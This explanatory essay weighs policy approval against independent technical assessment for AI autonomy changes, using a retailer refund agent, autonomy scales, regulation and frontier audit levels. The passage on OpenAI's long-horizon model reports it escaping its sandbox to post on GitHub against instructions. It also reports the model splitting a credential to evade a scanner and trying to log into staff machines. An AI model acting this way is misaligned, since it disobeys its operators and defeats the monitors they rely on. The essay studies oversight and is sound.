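# Independent technical assessment of changes in AI autonomy: whether policy approval alone can verify safety

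## What an autonomy change is and what its review decides

An autonomy change is any change that lets an automated system do more without a person's approval. For example, a bank lets software release payments that a clerk used to release. A carmaker sells a feature that steers and brakes while the driver looks elsewhere. A programmer tells an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files or filling in web forms) to stop asking before it runs commands. Someone usually approves the change first, such as a manager, a committee, a regulator or sometimes only the user. People disagree about how much that approval can establish. Some think an approving body can tell whether the change is safe by applying stated rules to the developer's own evidence. Others think nobody can tell until a technical assessor independent of the developer has examined the system itself.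 Some would make the assessor's independence depend on the size of the risk, and others doubt that anyone can yet verify such a system at all.

In an invented example, an online retailer uses an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a week. The agent reads each request, looks up the order and proposes a refund or a refusal, and a clerk confirms or overturns the proposal. The retailer now wants the agent to issue refunds below $100 itself. About 8,000 of the weekly requests fall under that limit, and clerks would still review the other 2,000.

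### Autonomy level and capability

A system's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy level is how much it may do without a person deciding or approving. The retailer's change does not alter the system's capability. The same model reads the same kind of request on Monday and on Tuesday, and only a number in a settings file changes.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a whole scheme on this separation. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make about how far an agent operates without its user, and they deny that it has to rise as models improve. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. An agent that can call nothing but a calculator has high autonomy if it works through calculations all day with nobody watching. Their five levels follow the role that remains for the user:

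1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator. User and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
3. Consultant. The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and direction.
4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it hits an obstacle, lacks a password or needs a sign-off on a consequential action.
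5. Observer. The user can read the logs and press an emergency switch, and has no other control.

The retailer's clerk is currently roughly an approver for every request. After the change, the clerk remains one for 2,000 requests and becomes close to an observer for the other 8,000. One agent can therefore work at two levels of autonomy on the same afternoon.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out an older scale for road vehicles, with six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). In the plain-language version from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the human drives and monitors up to level 2. At level 3 the system drives and the human must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready, but the system drives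 only within limited service areas. Level 5 removes that restriction. The level applies to the feature in use, since one car can offer several features at different levels. It describes the role that the design expects of the human, which may differ from what the human does in practice. In SAE's terms, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver and is neglecting the job.

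Neither scale measures autonomy well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Pilot participants had found the five user roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the survey instead used a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Developers gave quite different ratings for the same kinds of task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. The developer who controls the settings therefore seems to matter far more than the type of work, although these are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers at large, and most of the variance stayed unexplained.

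### Four ways autonomy rises

The most obvious way to increase an agent's autonomy is to widen its permissions, as when the retailer raises its limit from zero to $100, and later perhaps to $200. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing that places its agents on a three-level scale. At the "approve" setting, an agent needs the user's confirmation for every workflow it submits and for changes outside the user's own project folders. At "autopilot", it needs no confirmation for either. The platform's designers also found that a small permission can include a large one, because an agent allowed to write freely to its own configuration file may be able to change its own permissions. They therefore made such writes always require confirmation.

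A supplier can widen permissions too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several plans would run without the usual permission prompts. An automated classifier now blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and allows the rest. Customers on those plans who had never chosen a default got a more autonomous agent without deciding to. Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer so that their administrators could review the change.

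A change in autonomy is less visible when a new model runs under old permissions. Permissions limit what a model is allowed to do, and a stronger model may do more within those limits. Suppose the retailer's supplier swaps in a model that can resolve the puzzling requests its predecessor passed to a clerk. The limit is still $100, but fewer refunds reach a person. It is hard to say how much of the growth in autonomy comes about this way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an early 2026 Anthropic study, which found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic reasoned that better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, but the rise was steady. The company also pointed to users'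 growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, as one would expect if a model's capability and the autonomy it is given are separate.

The setting can also change. The retailer opens its site to outside sellers and has the same agent handle their refunds, with the same limit. The software and permissions are unchanged, but the agent now pays out other people's money under return policies it has never handled. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly found the same permission for their own tools acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment.

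Finally, autonomy can change because users stop checking. If the clerks confirm every proposal without reading it, they are in effect observers, though they are still formally approvers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this "rubber stamping" as an open problem at the approver level. Of these changes, a review is most likely to miss this one, because the system itself stays the same. Even the outside certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would stay in force, because they would lapse only when the model, tools or environment changed.

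The best figures on this come from coding agents. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the earlier study that The Decoder describes, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%, so some of them had probably switched from approving each action to interrupting the agent.

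A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic had an interest in the results because it was using them to justify a product, and testers in an artificial project had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

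But academic studies point in the same direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully read most of their agents' code were about as likely to do this as everyone else. Those who granted more autonomy did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards. Higher autonomy was associated with more unexamined approvals in 48 of 77 comparisons, and the researchers found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the consequences in its analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a script's name but not what the script would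 do.

### Who approves, and on what file

A user or manager usually approves small changes. An administrator can set the level for a whole company. Anthropic reports that Garner Health switched all 550 employees to the automatic mode through central settings. Larger changes may go to a safety board or risk committee, whose members come from engineering, operations, law and finance. A regulator may also be involved if the product can injure strangers, though not always at an early stage. NHTSA explains that US carmakers test and certify their own vehicles. States permit a limited number of self-driving vehicles to run trials on public streets. At the retailer, the head of customer service would probably approve the change after finance and security had looked at the proposal.

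The written procedure that US federal agencies follow to approve computer systems gives a fair idea of what the signatory sees. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards institute, a senior official must determine whether the security and privacy risk of operating a system is acceptable. The official receives an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, one or more assessment reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which is essentially a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The retailer's file might contain a page on the purpose of the change, a description of the agent and its permissions, test results, a record of what the clerks have overturned, a list of open problems and a plan for switching back.

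A buyer can include only some of the evidence in that file, because the supplier holds much of it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* summarises a survey of 30 agents at the end of 2025. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. For 23 of the 30, the researchers found no public information about third-party testing. They used only public documents, so a large customer may get more information under contract.

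### Finding the size of a risk and accepting it

The federal procedure separates testing from authorisation. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) puts the testing of controls and the assessment reports in one step, and the official's risk determination and authorisation in a later step.

The first job is technical assessment, which means examining and testing the system and its evidence to judge whether a safety claim holds. Under NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, for example, assessors determine whether security controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The second job is policy approval, in which managers, a board or a regulator decide that a change may go ahead because it meets stated rules and conditions.

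Suppose an assessor finds that 400 of the agent's 8,000 small refunds each week would go to people with no right to them, at an average of $30, for a weekly loss of $12,000. The retailer's managers have to decide whether saving clerks' time justifies that loss, because no test can settle it. But their approval does not change how many refunds go to the wrong people. If nobody has established that number, the managers have accepted a risk of unknown size, even if they followed their rules carefully.

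Assessors do both verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the purpose. If the retailer's rule is "refund when the parcel has come back", verification means checking whether the agent follows the rule, and validation means checking whether the rule is adequate, given that a fraudster can send back an empty box. When people ask whether anyone can "verify" that a system is safe, they usually mean both.

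A safety case brings the results together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a safety case as containing the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for each argument and the scope within which the case applies. A safety case for the retailer's own sales would not cover refunds for outside sellers.

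### What reading can settle and what needs a test

NIST distinguishes three methods of assessment: examine, interview and test. Examinations and interviews cover documents, settings, records and what people know. In NIST's account of automated assessment, a test compares the desired state or behaviour of a system with the actual one. Most items in the retailer's file contain both a claim that can be checked by examination or interview and one that needs a test.

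| Item in the file | Reading can settle | Only testing can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The settings contain a $100 limit | The agent cannot get round it, for instance by splitting a $180 refund in two |
| Accuracy | Clerks overturned 1% of small refunds | How many of the proposed refunds were wrong |
| Doubtful requests | A written rule sends them to a clerk | The agent recognises them |
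| Manipulation | The design includes a filter on customers' messages | A customer cannot talk the agent into a refund |
| Stop switch | A named manager has authority to use it | Payments stop when the manager uses it |
| New models | The supplier must give notice of them | A new model handles refunds as well as the old one |

The accuracy row is the easiest to misread, because the clerks' record looks like a test result but counts only the mistakes they catch. Suppose the agent proposes to pay all 8,000 small requests each week, and the clerks overturn 1% of them, or 80, always correctly. If the clerks catch every mistake, as a manager might assume, the agent makes 80 a week. If they catch only one in five, the agent makes 400, and the retailer already pays 320 of them. Removing the clerks adds 80 wrong payments a week in either case, but the total becomes 80 in the first case and 400 in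 the second. To find out how many mistakes the agent makes, somebody has to draw a random sample of requests and decide each one afresh, without seeing what the agent proposed or what the clerk did.

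## The case for approval on the developer's own evidence

The retailer's own staff could draw that random sample. They have the requests, the refund rules and the agent's logs, and could calculate an error rate by the end of the week. The head of customer service would then allow or refuse the higher limit and be responsible for the result. Many people think this is enough for both an online shop and a company that builds AI models.

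People who defend approval on the developer's own evidence make two claims, which critics tend to conflate. They say that internal testing verifies the system, and that approval makes a named person or board responsible, who can lose money or a job if the decision was a bad one. Few of them think that a signature verifies anything. They deny only that the tester has to come from outside the company.

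### Why the developer might be the best tester

The developer knows the system best. Its engineers chose the training data, can read the logs from months of use, and can change the system and test it again when they find a fault. Outside assessors often get only a few days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with a model called Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI is partly responsible for the short access, so it is a poor reason to keep assessors out. But even an assessor who has four weeks knows less about a model than the people who spent a year building it.

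Longer reviews also delay updates. Suppose the retailer's supplier updates its model six times a year, and each outside review takes 20 working days. The retailer would spend 24 weeks of the year waiting, with the older and perhaps worse model still paying refunds. Regulators accept some of this reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, lets makers of medical software agree on certain future changes with it in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan". AI companies have also fought over the length of reviews. PPC Land reports that a draft US executive order in May 2026 proposed a 90-day government review window for powerful models, and that the signed order cut it to 30 days. A consultant cited by the site says President Trump put off signing the stricter version after industry pushback.

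An assessor may also need to see material the developer wants to keep secret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows it to redact trade secrets and dangerous details from the risk reports it publishes. Under the policy, though, outside reviewers would receive a nearly complete copy and promise to keep confidential material private. Secrecy therefore makes outside review harder to arrange but does not seem to rule it out.

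The shortage of assessors is harder to overcome. Even Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. They could not examine every business that widens an agent's permissions, and a retailer with a $100 refund limit would be a low priority.

Assessors also need a standard to assess against. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that US nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they focus on damage to the reactor core, and that drug regulators can ask for trials on defined measures of health. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and he thinks mature methods could take decades to develop. Rules imposed too early could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He would have companies publish rough safety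 frameworks now and revise them often, as they do with their products, and he accepts that many will be poorly justified at first. This is a good argument against writing a bad standard into law, but a weaker one for internal review, because the developer's own testers have to work with the same immature methods.

These advantages help only if developers have a reason to look for bad news. Defenders of internal review reply that they do, because failures lead to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If the retailer's agent makes 400 wrong refunds a week, the $12,000 comes out of the retailer's own account, so its managers want an accurate count. They have less reason to want one once the agent handles refunds for outside sellers, because some of the loss then falls on people who had no say in the approval.

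### Self-certification of vehicles

The United States has relied on manufacturers' own evidence for car safety since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The federal government writes safety standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and other features. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets every applicable standard, then sells it without an outside check or prior approval from NHTSA. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if reasonable care would have shown it to be false.

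Recalls address safety problems found after vehicles go on sale. NHTSA buys some of these vehicles and tests them. If the agency or the manufacturer finds that a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and offer a free remedy.

The certificate is credible because the standards are public and specific, so anyone with a test track can repeat a braking test and check the manufacturer's claim. No comparable standard limits how many fraudulent refunds an AI agent may pay or how many destructive commands it may run. Vehicle law has a similar gap when a carmaker adds a driving feature that no standard covers. The manufacturer has nothing to certify about that feature, which leaves a recall as the only remedy.

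Recalls work better for software than for cars in one way, because a supplier can switch all its customers back to an older version within hours. But a recall cannot recover money that the agent has paid to a fraudster, or files that the agent has deleted without a backup.

### The EU's internal-control route

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies a similar principle to most uses it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III groups these uses into eight areas, which are biometrics (such as face recognition) and seven others, including education, hiring, credit, policing and migration. According to the second paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in those seven areas follow a procedure of "internal control" without a notified body, which is an outside certifier designated by a member state. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so managers could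 raise its limit without even this procedure.

Internal control has three steps, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Third, it verifies that its design and development process is consistent with that documentation. After these steps, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance.

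All three steps consist mainly of examining documents and processes. The Act separately requires providers to test high-risk systems, so a conscientious provider will have test results to examine. But a system can go on sale without any outsider checking whether the provider tested it well.

The legislators chose this route mostly because qualified assessors were scarce, not because they thought providers were better judges. In the explanatory paragraph on the European Commission's *Recital 125* page, they call it important to develop a procedure that involves notified bodies, given how complex these systems are. But they limit its use "at least in an initial phase", citing the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks. Presumably they meant that certifiers who know lifts and medical devices do not yet know hiring software. This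 reason would no longer apply if there were enough qualified assessors.

The route has no track record yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities. They also clarified that a product does not need a notified body just because it contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer can still rely on agreed standards instead if the law on that product allows it.

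### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

The companies that build the most capable models have also written rules for themselves. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, in July. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board normally hears of the decision afterwards. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

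Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the published report leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the executives do not have to wait for them. Another third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedure, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

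Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. But it made its own commitments less demanding in version 3 of its policy, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee adds that the company could always revise its policy, although outsiders easily got the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, says that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. It values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

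The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves outsiders more regularly. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's main clauses. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. The company will also engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to make its own assessment. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

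The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This verification does not cover whether the intended controls are good enough. At the retailer, the auditor could confirm that the $100 limit works and that the logs are complete without checking how many refunds go to the wrong people. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The clause on the auditor also does not require a favourable report before a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the agreement's terms as "police yourselves". That seems fair, although the companies have at least promised that someone else will look at the controls.

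### Two decisions at OpenAI

The best evidence for internal review comes from cases in which the developer gave something up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to a limited group of staff and monitored. In one evaluation, the model was told to post results only to Slack, the office messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. To do so, it had to get out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox and then used it to post.

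In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the scanner never processed the whole credential. Each step could look harmless on its own, so approving actions one at a time would not reliably have caught the workaround.

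OpenAI paused access to the model. Its engineers turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. They then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

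An outsider with four days would probably not have found all these failures, because they appeared in long runs, some of them during ordinary work. The people who found them could also retrain the model. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should release a model to a few users first, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it.

The account also shows the limits of internal testing. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had missed these failures, and by the time staff closed the GitHub submission, other participants had seen and used the model's method. OpenAI also graded its own results. The incidents it called low-severity included the model's failed attempts to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason, which another assessor might have graded differently. OpenAI gives no figure for how many bad actions the safeguards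 caught or missed.

The company went further in August and paused a major training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites its agents' July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of other workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

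Pauses like these delay a company's work. With the long-running model, OpenAI acted on failures that its own monitoring had found, which is evidence against the idea that internal review is only for show.

### What outsiders cannot count

Still, two pauses are little evidence of how often internal review works. The retailer had the same problem with its clerks, whose record of overturned refunds counted only the mistakes they caught. Reviewers who stopped two releases may have seen only two dangerous models, or they may have seen ten and let eight through. Outsiders read the same two announcements in either case, because a company seldom publishes the warnings it overruled. Investigations after accidents have the opposite bias, since they begin with something that got through.

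Honest reviewers can also err in favour of the result that suits them, especially where the evidence is unclear. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) explains its decision in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admits that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024 the company also reported that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both admissions, but the people who made each judgement worked for a company that wanted to release the model.

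Much then depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that an earlier statement of the company's approach to gradual release tipped it towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, a model with honest but inconclusive test results would be released under OpenAI's rule but delayed under a rule requiring the developer to show that the model was safe.

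Liability does not fully correct for this, because it applies only after harm has occurred. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to the system and find a defendant who can pay. A shop will notice missing money sooner or later, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never learn of the mistake. Damages from a large enough disaster would also exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make the developer take the whole risk into account.

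Defenders can answer that outside assessors make mistakes too, and that these also come to light only after harm. That answer is probably good enough for a change like the retailer's, because the retailer bears most of the loss, can check a random sample every week and can put the limit back to zero in a minute. The answer is much less convincing for the company that supplies the model, since one bad release can reach thousands of businesses at once, and most of them will never see the tests behind it.

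## The case for requiring outside technical assessors

A business that cannot see its supplier's tests has to take the supplier's word for them unless an outsider has also examined the model. Many researchers and a growing number of legislators want more outside examinations, and some want them to be compulsory. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluations.

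Supporters often argue that policy approval cannot show that a system is safe, so an outsider must check it. This argument conflates the need to examine the system with the question of who should examine it.

### From approval to assessment

A safety claim is about how a system behaves in a particular setting. For the retailer's agent, the claim might be that no more than 300 of the small refunds it pays by itself each week will go to the wrong people. An approval records only that the file met the company's conditions. It changes what the agent is allowed to do without affecting how the agent judges a photograph of a broken kettle.

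Approval creates no new evidence, so it is only as reliable as the evidence in the file, whether that is a sound test or just the supplier's assurance that the agent is accurate. Additional signatures don't make the approval more reliable if everyone who signs has read the same file.

Approving bodies often improve the evidence. A committee may ask awkward questions, send the file back and insist on a larger sample, but learning about the agent from that sample is a technical assessment. The conditions for approval may also rest on years of testing, as a braking standard does. The approving body then doesn't have to work out a safe stopping distance, but somebody still has to test the new car's brakes on a track.

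So somebody must examine the system, but the argument so far doesn't show who it should be. The retailer's own analyst could check a random sample of 400 small requests. If 20 of the agent's proposals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, or 400 wrong refunds a week, with a likely range of about 230 to 570 because of sampling error. An outside assessor who drew the same sample and judged each request the same way would get the same answer.

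### From assessment to independence

The case for outside assessors needs further premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers several, the most obvious being conflict of interest. A developer wants to release its product, so its safety staff may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

A conflict of interest can matter even if nobody lies. Suppose eight of the analyst's 20 errors are doubtful, such as refunds for parcels that the courier collected but the warehouse never scanned. The estimate is 400 wrong refunds a week if the analyst counts them as errors and 240 if not. The retailer has promised to stay below 300, so the analyst's judgement on these eight cases determines whether the change goes ahead, and the analyst's manager is hoping for the lower number.

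Even an honest team can share a blind spot. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. If the people who wrote the refund rules never thought of a fraudster returning an empty box, they probably won't test for it either. Brundage and colleagues also cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, which found problems that developers fixed before release. These tests are good evidence that new examiners find things the developer missed, but they don't show that the examiners must come from another organisation, because a second team inside the retailer might also think of the empty box.

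Outside assessors are most clearly needed because other people must be able to trust the finding. Suppose the analyst did everything right and the error rate really is 1%. Neither a seller whose money the agent will soon be paying out nor an insurer can tell that figure from one the retailer has manipulated. Brundage and colleagues add that a market where claims can't be checked penalises careful developers, who pay for thorough tests while careless ones make the same claims for less.

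The case for an outside assessor is weak while the agent pays out only the retailer's own money. It is much stronger once the agent handles other sellers' money, and stronger still for the supplier, because its customers cannot inspect the model.

Brundage and colleagues worry that if outside assessment is voluntary and only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear the cost and the public will remain exposed to the rest. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both concerns are probably right, since a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer and is also likely to do the minimum if forced to take part.

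### What a supervised record measures

A fresh assessment is more urgent when an agent's autonomy changes, because most of the evidence on file dates from when people still approved the agent's actions. A good record from that period reflects the combined performance of the agent and its supervisors.

The clerks' record includes only the mistakes they catch, and they may catch very few. Refund clerks may perform differently from programmers in an experiment, but if they caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers caught the dangerous command (13.6%), 80 overturned refunds a week would mean that the agent was making about 590 mistakes a week.

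Clerks can also overturn fewer refunds because they tire and catch fewer errors, which makes the agent appear to be getting better. A retailer that raises the limit once clerks overturn fewer than 1% of proposals, a rule many managers would consider prudent, could end up removing its clerks because they had stopped paying attention.

A random sample does not depend on what the clerks catch, but it includes only requests that customers sent while clerks were reading them. Some fraudsters avoid a shop where a person looks at every claim. A clerk may also notice that 300 requests in one morning came from the same address, while an agent that handles each request separately would pay them all. An assessor therefore also has to test the agent alone, for example by sending it invented fraudulent requests while it has no access to real money.

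The retailer could get similar evidence by letting the agent pay refunds under $10 and checking a sample every week, as defenders of gradual release would suggest. This is also a technical assessment, and perhaps a better one than an outsider could do in a month. But the agent's mistakes during the trial have real consequences. These are minor when refunds are under $10, but would be serious if the agent could delete a hospital's records.

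### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for assessing the companies that build the most capable models. In a "frontier AI audit", a third party with deep access to unpublished information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. A system counts as frontier if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best.

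The audit should cover the whole company, because a favourable finding about one system can mislead. A developer might submit its best-behaved product while its staff use an internal version with broader permissions. It might also enable a new tool after the audit, which can change how the system behaves even though the model is the same.

The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor has taken less on trust, not that the company is safer. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

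| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; versions of one system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
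| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' internals, logs, safety cases and staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, sometimes with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model and process, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Several accredited auditors under an oversight body |
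| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. When the paper came out in January 2026, only AAL-1 was feasible. The paper estimated that AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2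 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The level available in January therefore provides only some of the benefits of independence. An AAL-1 auditor has a fresh view and may well find something the developer's team overlooked. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and those are the statements a distrustful customer wants checked. The paper's suitably modest example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that, after three weeks of testing, the auditor has found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the AAL-2 example, the auditor has repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. That would be much more useful to a customer who suspects the company of choosing its best results.

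An audit at these prices makes no sense for the retailer's refund limit. At $12,000 a week, wrong refunds would take 25 to 50 weeks to equal the cost of an AAL-1 audit. But for a supplier with 5,000 business customers, the same audit would cost $60 to $120 per customer. So the proposal covers frontier developers and leaves out companies that only build on their models. Brundage and colleagues expect separate checks to cover high-risk uses. These would be necessary because a model's auditor would never see the retailer's refund rules or meet its clerks.

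They would have private auditors do most of the work under public oversight, because governments struggle to keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and so have a professional interest in more auditing. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers.

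### Autonomy certificates

An AAL describes how thoroughly a company has been checked, and the company can keep the same AAL after it gives an agent more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates" for the agents themselves. Each would state the highest of five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

To get a certificate, the developer would give a third-party body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would then run private tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. Otherwise, the developer could revise the agent or the case and apply again.

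Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy through an assisted evaluation. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the tester looks for the least user help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that succeeds is at level 5, where the user only observes. If it fails, the user starts approving and rejecting actions, as at level 4. If that is not enough, the user adds advice and preferences, as at level 3, and so on down the scale. To save money, a tester can start at the level that seems right for the agent and adjust from there.

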